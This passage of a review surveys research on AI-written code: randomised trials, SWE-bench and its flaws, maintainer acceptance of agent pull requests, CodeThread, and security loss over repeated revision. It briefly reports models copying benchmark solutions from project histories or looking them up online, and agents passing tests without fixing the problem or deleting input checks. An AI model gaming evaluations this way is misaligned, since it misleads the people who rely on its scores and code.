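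The other trial was run by a Copilot customer, the Australian bank ANZ. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bank tested Copilot on more than 100 of its own engineers in June and July 2023. For one week, half of them solved six Python puzzles with Copilot while the other half solved the same puzzles without it, and the next week they swapped. In this crossover design, each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out and the trial needs far fewer participants than one comparing separate groups.

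The bank's engineers reported an average of 18 minutes per puzzle with Copilot and 31 without. Their Copilot code had significantly fewer bugs and code smells. It also passed 12.9% more of the tests, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Security could not be compared because SonarQube found a vulnerability in only one data point.

The quality results come from 17 engineers. None of them had more bugs with Copilot, and the reported probability of such a result by chance was 0.033. That is close to the probability of five coin tosses all landing heads, which is 1 in 32, or 0.031. So probably only four or five of the engineers had a different number of bugs in the two weeks, and the others didn't affect the result. Chatterjee and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement, and dropped 22 attempts in which the engineer couldn't solve the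 puzzle. A hundred people doing twelve puzzles each should have produced around 1,200 answers, but the bank collected 200. The volunteers who kept filling in surveys may well have been the ones who were enjoying the experiment.

Both trials found results in AI's favour, and both used short, self-contained tasks with no existing system to fit into. In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study, which did use an existing system, developers without AI moved code between classes far more often, while those with AI did more renaming and local tidying. A difference like that can't show up in an 85-line exercise.

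### Two early answers on security

User studies of Codex, OpenAI's early code model and not its current agent of the same name, disagree about its effect on security. Perry and colleagues (2023), cited by Borg and colleagues, asked people to solve small security-related problems, such as encrypting a message, with or without a Codex assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In the same year, Sandoval and colleagues reported on 58 students who wrote a shopping-list program in C. The students with a Codex-based assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others, which the researchers took as a sign that the added risk was small.

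The tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues chose problems where the obvious solution is often unsafe, so an assistant that offers the obvious solution will do badly on them. A linked list in C is also easy to get wrong, but students make those mistakes without an assistant. Both samples were small by the 16/d² rule, so the results may also differ by chance.

In the early experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into rewording their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities. This hints that method matters, but nobody had assigned them to be sceptical, and people who doubt an assistant may know more about security. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) still describes the findings on quality as unsettled, noting that some controlled studies find no significant rise in vulnerabilities. Models have changed so much since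 Codex that neither early study is good evidence about current tools.

### Whether the developer understands the result

A disciplined process usually depends on someone who can read the code and spot its faults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI weakens that ability. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the unfavourable result runs against its commercial interest.

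In one experiment, 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, were randomly split into two groups of 26. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. One group could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could see their code and write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

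The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, but reports it as 17%. The effect size was d = 0.74. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails, and debugging is the skill a reviewer of AI code most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

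Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code, and then questioned it until they understood the code, averaged 86%. The last group is tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so more curious developers may have scored higher however they used it. Still, this is the closest these trials come to comparing careful and careless use, and careful use looks much better.

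Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show why small trials often exaggerate effects. In a pilot with 20 people, the quiz gap was d = 1.7. They expected it to shrink, planned the main study for 0.85, and found 0.74. Some of the drop may be because they had added hints about Python syntax to the tasks. But a small trial can detect an effect only if it looks large, so the effects it reports tend to be overestimates. The ANZ results on bugs and code smells may be overestimates for the same reason.

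The quiz came minutes after the task and covered a library that was new to everyone, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget a system they already know. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half of them had been coding for at least seven years. The trial does suggest that a process with human review can weaken that review if reviewers learn new tools by delegating to AI.

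### The disappearing control group

In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a trial that randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Like the crossover at ANZ, this design gets many more comparisons from a few people. It also tested developers on real work. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

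METR's trial measured time, not code quality, which METR has studied separately by asking project maintainers to review agents' changes. But the result also matters for the quality trials. If experienced developers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, then self-reported times, like those at ANZ and many of those in Borg and colleagues' experiment, deserve little weight. A developer's impression that the AI's code was good perhaps deserves even less, since bad structure is often harder to notice than a missed deadline.

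In METR's follow-up (2026), returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with the AI of late 2025 (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so they stayed out of the experiment or withheld the tasks best suited to AI. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, and that the true effect could be much larger among the people and tasks left out.

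In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. A stern warning reduced this to about 25%, and they solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

The bias fairly clearly understates how much AI speeds up work, because the missing tasks are those where AI helps most. Its effect on quality comparisons could go either way. The developers still willing to code by hand in 2026 may be craftspeople who set an unusually high standard, which would make AI code look worse than it should, or ordinary developers who are out of practice, which would make it look better. Researchers can no longer assume that a random group told to work by hand will match the quality that hand-written code used to have.

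None of these trials assigned a process. Participants chose whether to plan, test or review, so the trials provide evidence on whether AI-assisted code is as good as hand-written code when developers follow their existing habits. They also provide almost no evidence on the quality of code from agents. Only METR's follow-up is recent enough to reflect the AI of late 2025, and its published estimates are about speed. There may not yet be a trial that gives developers an agent and randomly requires half of them to write a specification or pass a design review.

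A randomised trial comparing AI-assisted coding with and without a disciplined process would be easier to run than a trial against hand-written code. Developers could use the same agent throughout, so those who refuse to work without one would have no reason to drop out. Each developer could do some tasks under the process and some without it. The trial would show whether the process improves AI-assisted code, but not whether that code is as good as hand-written code.

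## AI and human code compared on the same tasks

If few programmers are willing to work without AI, researchers can instead use code that people wrote before the tools existed. Open-source projects publicly record each reported problem, the code at the time and the change that fixed it. A researcher can restore the old code, give an agent the same report and compare its change with the human one. But the person and the agent worked under different conditions, and the model may have seen the human fix in its training data.

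### SWE-bench and its flaws

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known collection of such tasks. It draws them from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem report and the old code, but not the tests used to check its solution. Some tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. AI companies then reported scores on this set, called SWE-bench Verified, with each new model.

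The human fix always scores 100% because the tests came with it. Another programmer working from the same report, without seeing the tests, would fail some of them, so a model that resolves 60% of the tasks is less than 40 points behind that programmer.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that some tasks are faulty. Engineers checked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82). In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the report describes only one of them.

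The other reason is contamination, meaning that the tasks had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the report, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial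 Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Faulty tests lower an agent's score, while incomplete tests and memorised answers raise it. The net effect is unknown, and it also affects the two most careful comparisons of agent and human code, since both use these benchmarks.

### What project maintainers accept

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, notice problems that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models from mid-2024 to late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell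 the reviewers where any of the changes came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Many of the rejections were probably over details, since they rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate that code could get from these maintainers and divides each model's rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its scaled score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%.

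On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the scaling, the gap is 34.9 points. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable because that figure is based on 47 changes. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The model in the example would score 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end.

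In the unscaled figures, which are easier to interpret, the maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that had passed all the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

Reviewers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes were wordy, ignored the project's conventions or were otherwise poor code. Others broke something elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported problem even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing changes to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic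 models.

METR also checked for the opposite error, good code that fails the tests. Of the 296 changes, 31 had failed. These came from 27 tasks, and maintainers judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution in only one of those tasks. The sample is small, but it suggests that the faulty tests OpenAI found did not distort this comparison much.

METR removed the agents' leftover debugging files and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which a real project would often require. These conditions favoured the AI. The human code also had an advantage, because the projects had already merged it once and a reviewer might have recognised it.

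The biggest difference in conditions was that each agent submitted its work once, while the human developers had usually received reviewers' comments and had a chance to respond before their code was merged. METR says it did not compare AI and humans under equal conditions, and expects that better prompting and feedback could fix many of the quality problems. In effect, it compared AI code written largely without a process to human code written with one. The result is good evidence that a 2025 agent's first submission falls short of reviewed human code, but it doesn't show how the agent would have done after one round of comments.

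The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, which is not statistically significant, when the trend includes only models that were the best available at release.

### Building on agent code

Maintainers judge how hard a change will be to live with, and a more direct approach is to make somebody live with it. Patel and colleagues, who found that agents fail more often when they build on agent code, did this with a method called CodeThread. It works in four steps:

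1. The researchers take a benchmark task and delete the contents of the functions that the fix will have to change, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it from that description. The human version is simply the project's original code.
3. The agent's version stays in the study only if it passes the tests that the original passed and fails those that the original failed. Both versions then behave alike, as far as the tests can tell, and both still have the problem that the benchmark task describes.
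4. The same agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once on each version, and the project's own tests decide whether it succeeded.

In the online shop, this would mean deleting the code that counts requests and having an agent rewrite it. The agent would then exempt staff from the request limit, once in the team's original code and once in the rewrite. The agent, the task and the tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference in the results should come from the code the agent started from.

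The pool held 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and FeatBench, which consists of requests for new features. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Different models lost different tasks in step 3, so the head-to-head comparison rests on the 406 tasks that all four had in common. Here are the published percentages converted back into numbers of tasks:

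| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) | −25 |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) | −39 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) | −25 |

Averaged over the four models, the resolve rate fell by about 5.5 points. The headline drop of 13.1 points is for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Overall, GPT-5 did as well on its own code as on human code.

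Of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 showed a drop, one was level and three favoured agent code. Some of the extreme figures mean very little because only 16 FeatBench tasks were common to all the models. Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench comes from one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points comes from two. Across all the benchmarks, the average drop was largest for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1.

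In 454 of roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts, the agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other, and these pairs are the most informative. The agent succeeded only on the human-written version in 292 of them (64.3%) and only on the agent-written version in 162 (35.7%). A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance if authorship made no difference. However, each agent tried each version only once, and agents often get different results on the same input, so chance probably decided many of the 454 cases, in one direction or the other.

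Patel and colleagues then used logistic regression on the 405 cases with complete data. The method estimates how much each of several features shifts the odds that human code was the version that worked. They tried 12 features, and three were statistically significant:

| Feature | Odds ratio in favour of human code (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The agent's first version changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92) |
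| The follow-up change was longer on agent code than on human code | 1.88 (1.02 to 3.46) |
| The task was easier for the other three models | 1.42 (1.12 to 1.78) |

An odds ratio of 1.83 means, for example, that if human code won 58% of the cases in which the agent had kept the original input checks (odds of 1.4), it would win 72% of those in which the agent had changed them (odds of 1.4 × 1.83 = 2.56). The complexity and length of the agent's first version made no detectable difference, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03. The model as a whole explained little of which version won. Because 12 features were tested, only the result for task difficulty would survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so changes to the input checks are a plausible but not yet established cause.

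An earlier version of the research, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, also reported larger increases in complexity and wordiness in agent code. This is consistent with the regression, because agent code can be more complex on average without that complexity causing the next agent's problems.

### Do the follow-up tests favour human code?

The project's developers wrote the follow-up tests with their own code in mind. A test might therefore fail because the agent's version raises an error where the human version returned an empty value, even if raising the error is the better design. Patel and colleagues' labels can't distinguish worse choices from merely different ones, because the language model that assigned the labels had instructions to treat the human code as the correct reference.

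To measure how often this could matter, they had a language model examine 262 cases in which human code had won and the agent's first version differed in substance from the original. The difference survived the follow-up change in 86% of them, but it led to the failing test in only 54 (20.6%). Nearly all the others failed for reasons that nobody has identified. Even if all 54 failures were unfair, human code would still lead by 238 cases to 162, or about 60% to 40%. Biased tests of this kind could therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Tests that require a function name nobody mentioned are less of a concern here, because the agent will usually fail them on both versions.

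The generated descriptions may also make the comparison unfair. Patel and colleagues print one for a function in Astropy, an astronomy library. According to this description, the function should raise an error if its two inputs are incompatible, but the step-by-step account of how the function works includes no such check. The language model that wrote the description may have invented this requirement. If so, an agent that followed the description would be recorded as departing from the human code.

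Memorised answers could favour human code as well. If a model has memorised the real fix, that fix will suit the original code better than a rewrite. If this explained the gap, the drops should be largest on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found much more memorisation than on SWE-Bench Pro. But three of the four models had larger drops on SWE-Bench Pro. This is some evidence against memorisation as the main cause, though the comparison isn't clean because SWE-Bench Pro tasks also involve more files.

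In CodeThread, as in METR's review, the human code went through a process that the agent's code did not. The human code came from established projects, where other people had normally reviewed it, while the agent's code only had to pass the tests. A further experiment could add a reviewer to step 2 to see whether the gap closes. CodeThread also stops after one follow-up task, so it can't show whether the losses build up over many rounds.

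### Half a million short functions

Some much larger comparisons don't use tests. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, collected 507,044 Python and Java functions that people had published on GitHub, each with a short description of its purpose. GPT-3.5 (the ChatGPT model of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B each wrote a version of every function from its description. Static analysis tools then inspected all four versions.

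| | Human | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a flagged defect | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java functions with a flagged defect | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Python functions with a suspected security weakness | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java functions with a suspected security weakness | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Average lines per Python function | 12.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
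| Average lines per Java function | 13.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that, on average, the models did slightly better than people at Python and much worse at Java, but results varied widely by model. DeepSeek-Coder's Java was very poor, while Qwen's had fewer flagged defects than the human code and GPT-3.5's had about as many. In Python, only GPT-3.5 did better than people. Any overall figure for "AI code" from this study is an average of these three models, all now far behind current ones.

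The security result is more consistent. The human code had the fewest suspected weaknesses in both languages, though Qwen's Python came close. The types of weakness also differed. GPT-3.5's Python had 13,419 matches for code that might let an attacker run commands on the machine, compared with 2,243 in the human Python. DeepSeek-Coder's Java had 30,031 matches for writing sensitive information to log files, compared with 3,736 in the human Java. Like Kraishan's counts, these are pattern matches, not confirmed weaknesses.

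The count of defects is much less reliable. Almost half of the 429,247 warnings about human Python code were for using data that a class marks as private, which Cotroneo and colleagues say experienced programmers often do on purpose. A method cut out of its class can also trigger this warning by using that class's private data, so the study's design may have produced some of these warnings. The most common problem flagged in Qwen's Python, with 213,264 warnings, was a function ignoring one of its inputs.

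That complaint and the length of the functions point to the study's main weakness, which is that some of the AI code may look clean because it is incomplete. The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones or shorter. A real function usually handles cases that its one-line description doesn't mention, and a model given only the description has no information about them. Nobody ran any of the code, and a three-line function that does half the job can still have no flagged defects.

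A smaller study did run some of its code, and shows how far apart cleanliness and correctness can be. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solve Python puzzles from programming contests and websites. They used it in three ways: with the question alone, with sample solutions added to the question, and after fine-tuning, which means extra training on example answers. SonarQube found far fewer bugs in the AI solutions than in the human ones. The researchers also ran 15 solutions of each kind, and a different ranking emerged:

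| Source of the code | Solutions that worked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Human | 15 |
| GPT-4o with the question alone | 8 |
| GPT-4o with sample solutions | 13 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 7 |

The fine-tuned model produced the cleanest code by SonarQube's measures and the fewest working programs. The version given sample solutions did best of the three, but those samples were human answers to the same question, so they showed it how to solve the problem. The human score of 15 is also unsurprising, because the dataset consists of solutions that the people who compiled it had tested.

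SonarQube's bug counts are also weaker evidence than they look. Santa Molison and colleagues report human "bug rates" of 71% to 87%, but their percentages for the four groups add up to 100 at each difficulty level, so they are shares of all the bugs found, not the percentage of programs with a bug. A group with more programs will tend to have a larger share even if its code is no worse. The fine-tuned model answered 480 test questions from a collection of 10,000, so its share might have been small whatever the quality of its code. Contest code is an odd standard for maintainability too, since programmers write it under time pressure and rarely look at it again.

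Coppola and colleagues plan to compare fixes by modern agents with human fixes in 450 established projects, which have about 628,000 reported issues. They will restore each project to its state before a human fix and have agents fix the same issue from its description. The agents will run on GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5. The study will only use human fixes from before 2021, to make sure that people wrote them. It will check whether the agents change the right parts of the program, whether their fixes add more technical debt than the human ones, and whether the debt grows faster over successive releases.

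The design has weaknesses that a larger sample won't fix. The agents won't have access to a project's later history, but the projects include the Linux kernel and Mozilla's software, and a model may well have memorized their developers' fixes in training. The long-term result will also be partly simulated. For each release, the researchers will add up the differences between the agent's fixes and the human ones and apply the total to the project's actual measurements. This assumes that each fix has the same effect regardless of earlier changes, but technical debt is a problem mainly because earlier shortcuts make later changes harder. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a first approximation. Because they measure quality with static analysis, they may also find the kind of differences that didn't predict trouble in CodeThread.

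### Tests of 2026 models

The newest model in METR's review came out in September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Ruby on Rails (2026), which maintains a popular framework for building websites, published scores for 17 models in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 92%, Kimi K3 scored 90%, and the lowest score was 65%. The differences between the top scores could be due to chance, since each model attempted each task only three times.

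A stricter test, FrontierCode, measures whether a maintainer would merge the code. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks, based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers that a maintainer would insist on, such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of all the criteria it meets, including style and readability. Grading combines tests, automatic checks and language models.

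One task asks the agent to create a function that prints warnings and to use it everywhere in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. No ordinary test would fail because of this, but the maintainer had made it a reason to reject the code.

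In June 2026, Opus 4.8 was the best model on FrontierCode, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the hardest 100, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. The rise from 34% to 55% in four months is only a rough measure of progress because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, the later version gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, and Cognition has since replaced it with a third version.

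These scores are averages of partial marks, so 54.6% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 54.6% of the changes. Cognition's announcement also has no score for human programmers given the same short instructions and a single attempt. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human changes they saw, so a human score would probably be well below 100%. Without one, FrontierCode can show that the newest agents write more acceptable code than their predecessors, but not how close they are to human programmers.

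## Experiments on repeated rounds of AI revision

METR's maintainers judged agents' first submissions, and CodeThread gave each agent only one follow-up task, so neither shows what happens when an AI keeps revising its own code. Coding agents usually do this in a loop, in which the model gets the result of a check and writes a new version, until the check finds no problem or the allowed rounds run out. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes this loop as a common way to make generated code more secure, and notes that programmers also use it with tests and compiler errors to make code correct. In the online shop, for example, an agent might write a rate limiter that lets the sixty-first request through. When a test fails, the agent gets the failure message and changes `>` to `>=`.

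### Outside feedback and self-criticism

That failure message is outside feedback, which comes from something other than the model, such as a compiler, a test, a static analyser or a human reviewer. Self-generated feedback is the model's assessment of its own draft. A failed test gives the model information it did not have. Without that information, an agent that overlooked the shop's three servers while writing the limiter may well overlook them again while rereading it.

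Two early versions of the revision loop date from 2023. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues), a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) puts Self-Refine's gains at about 20%. In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues), a model writes notes on why an attempt failed and reads them before the next attempt, so its self-criticism is based on an outside result.

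Gains like these can be misleading because a revision loop calls the model several times and the baseline calls it once. With eight calls, a team could have the model revise one draft seven times, or write eight separate drafts and keep the best. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques with keeping the best of several drafts, on four models, giving both sides the same number of calls (four, eight or sixteen). Kadam picked the best draft with a ranking that relied heavily on static analysis. On measures that the ranking did not use, the chosen drafts matched or beat self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, and did the same against a separate reviewer agent.

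A loop that fed a static analyser's warnings back to the model beat picking the best draft, but only on the analyser's issue counts. An AI judge rated the loop's code lower than the best draft for every model. Revising code against a single tool seems mainly to improve the code's results on that tool.

Even good outside feedback may add little. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, had an agent running on Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt 55 real bug fixes over four rounds. After the first round, some runs got no information about the previous attempt, some got the previous patch, and some got the patch plus the tests that still failed. The three groups did about equally well, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. With only 55 tasks, a modest benefit from the test results could have gone undetected. Some of the shrinkage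 occurred because the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were the hardest ones.

### Ten rounds of "improving" secure code

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten pieces of C and Java code, for tasks such as password storage and file handling, in which scanners and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. The requests were for faster code, new features, better security or unspecified improvements. The model received no test results or scanner warnings, and no person intervened between rounds.

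Shukla and colleagues found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per version in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Their headline result is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Since the original code had none, the rise must be relative to some early round, but they don't say which. They also describe the damage as accelerating, but their averages rise more slowly towards the end.

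They advise a human review after at most three rounds. Only the security requests provide evidence that early rounds help. In those, 27% of rounds made the code more secure overall, and most of them were among the first three. These rounds typically added input checks and error handling. Later rounds often cancelled the gains, for example when the model replaced calls to a standard encryption library with its own code.

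In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs of 25 to 392 lines. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, making 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, a static scanner reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

| What the request asked for | Vulnerabilities found over ten rounds (Shukla and colleagues) | Chains with more vulnerabilities after ten rounds (Chen and colleagues) |
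|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 | 28.6% |

Asking for security worked best in both studies, but more than a quarter of those chains (a reported 28.6%) still ended up worse. The exact figure is doubtful because 96 chains and four kinds of request should give 24 chains per group, and no whole number out of 24 gives 28.6%.

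Both studies started with code that was already good, so it had much more room to get worse than to improve. Neither compared the AI with people making the same ten rounds of changes, and a person who adds ten features to a small program will also introduce some vulnerabilities.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three models from 2024 and 2025, this time counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Security was worse at the end of 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. We can't tell from these figures whether newer models do better, because the 43.7% for GPT-4o covers all severities. With Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the average number of serious vulnerabilities fell very slightly. However, Claude Opus 4.5, as reviewer, found more reliability problems, such as unfinished methods, in roughly half of all chains.

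Results look better when the code starts out flawed and the model gets a list of the flaws. Agyekum and Santos studied code that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote in Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers and networks. After each version, the model received a security scanner's warnings, for up to five rounds of repair. The share of security checks passed rose from 73% to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6%. In 24.8% of the repair steps, at least one check that had previously passed failed. In most of these cases, the code set up several resources and only some of them failed the check. Counting only clear reversals, the figure was 5.2%. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds.

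The newest models in these security studies had only one round of revision. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked five assistants, including ones running GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to build a website with a login system. Each assistant then received a checklist based on US government guidelines, listed the items its own code did not meet, and fixed them. The revised code was more secure than code from a single request that already included the checklist. This finding is encouraging, but the study was small, covering one type of application and relying mostly on manual checks.

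### An invented model of fixing and breaking

These results fit together if each round both fixes defects and creates new ones. The numbers in the following model are invented and come from no study. Suppose that each round fixes a share *f* of the defects and adds *b* new ones:

defects after the round = (1 − *f*) × defects before + *b*

The count stops changing when a round fixes as many defects as it adds (*f* × defects = *b*). Over many rounds, it therefore tends towards *b*/*f*, whatever its starting value. If each round fixes half the defects (*f* = 0.5) and adds one (*b* = 1), the count tends towards 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

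| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor code, *b* = 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Good code, *b* = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Poor code with a gate, *b* = 0.2 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Good code with a gate, *b* = 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

The loop moves code toward 2 defects whatever its starting quality, so it improves the poor code and damages the good code. Each round halves the remaining distance, so the early rounds change the count most. The gate in the last two rows rejects most changes that would add a defect. This lowers the long-run count to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the good code now improves too.

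In practice, a gate usually rejects a whole change, including any fixes in it. If this cut *f* from 0.5 to 0.25, the long-run count would be 0.8, still much better than 2. The model also assumes that *f* and *b* stay constant. If the easy defects are fixed first, *f* falls over time, and code that improved at first can start to get worse. A request for a new feature probably has a larger *b* than a request for a small repair. A gate lowers *b* only for the kinds of defect it can detect.

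### Gates and hard constraints

Chen and colleagues tested for that last problem. In one of their examples, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and the model deleted the function that checked user input. The scanner reported nothing new because the database queries were still written safely, but the program had lost a layer of protection.

Their system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, first searches the code for security features such as input validation and permission checks, and locks the important ones. The model then makes the requested change. A gate accepts the new version only if the tests pass, the scanner finds no additional vulnerabilities, the change is not too large, and the locked features are still there. After a rejection, the model gets a description of the failure and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system keeps the old version.

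They compared this with simpler protections, using GPT-5-Nano and apparently 96 chains for each method. The published percentages convert to these numbers of chains:

| Protection | More serious vulnerabilities found by the scanner | More hidden security problems found by an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 12 |
| Self-criticism | 11 | 10 |
| Tests must pass | 10 | 22 |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 0 | 20 |
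| Tests and scanner together | 0 | 12 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0 | 2 |

Self-criticism made almost no difference. The scanner gate worked as designed, but hidden problems remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that a scanner gate makes hidden problems more common, but a gap between 12 and 20 chains would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The drop from 12 to 2 is much less likely to be due to chance.

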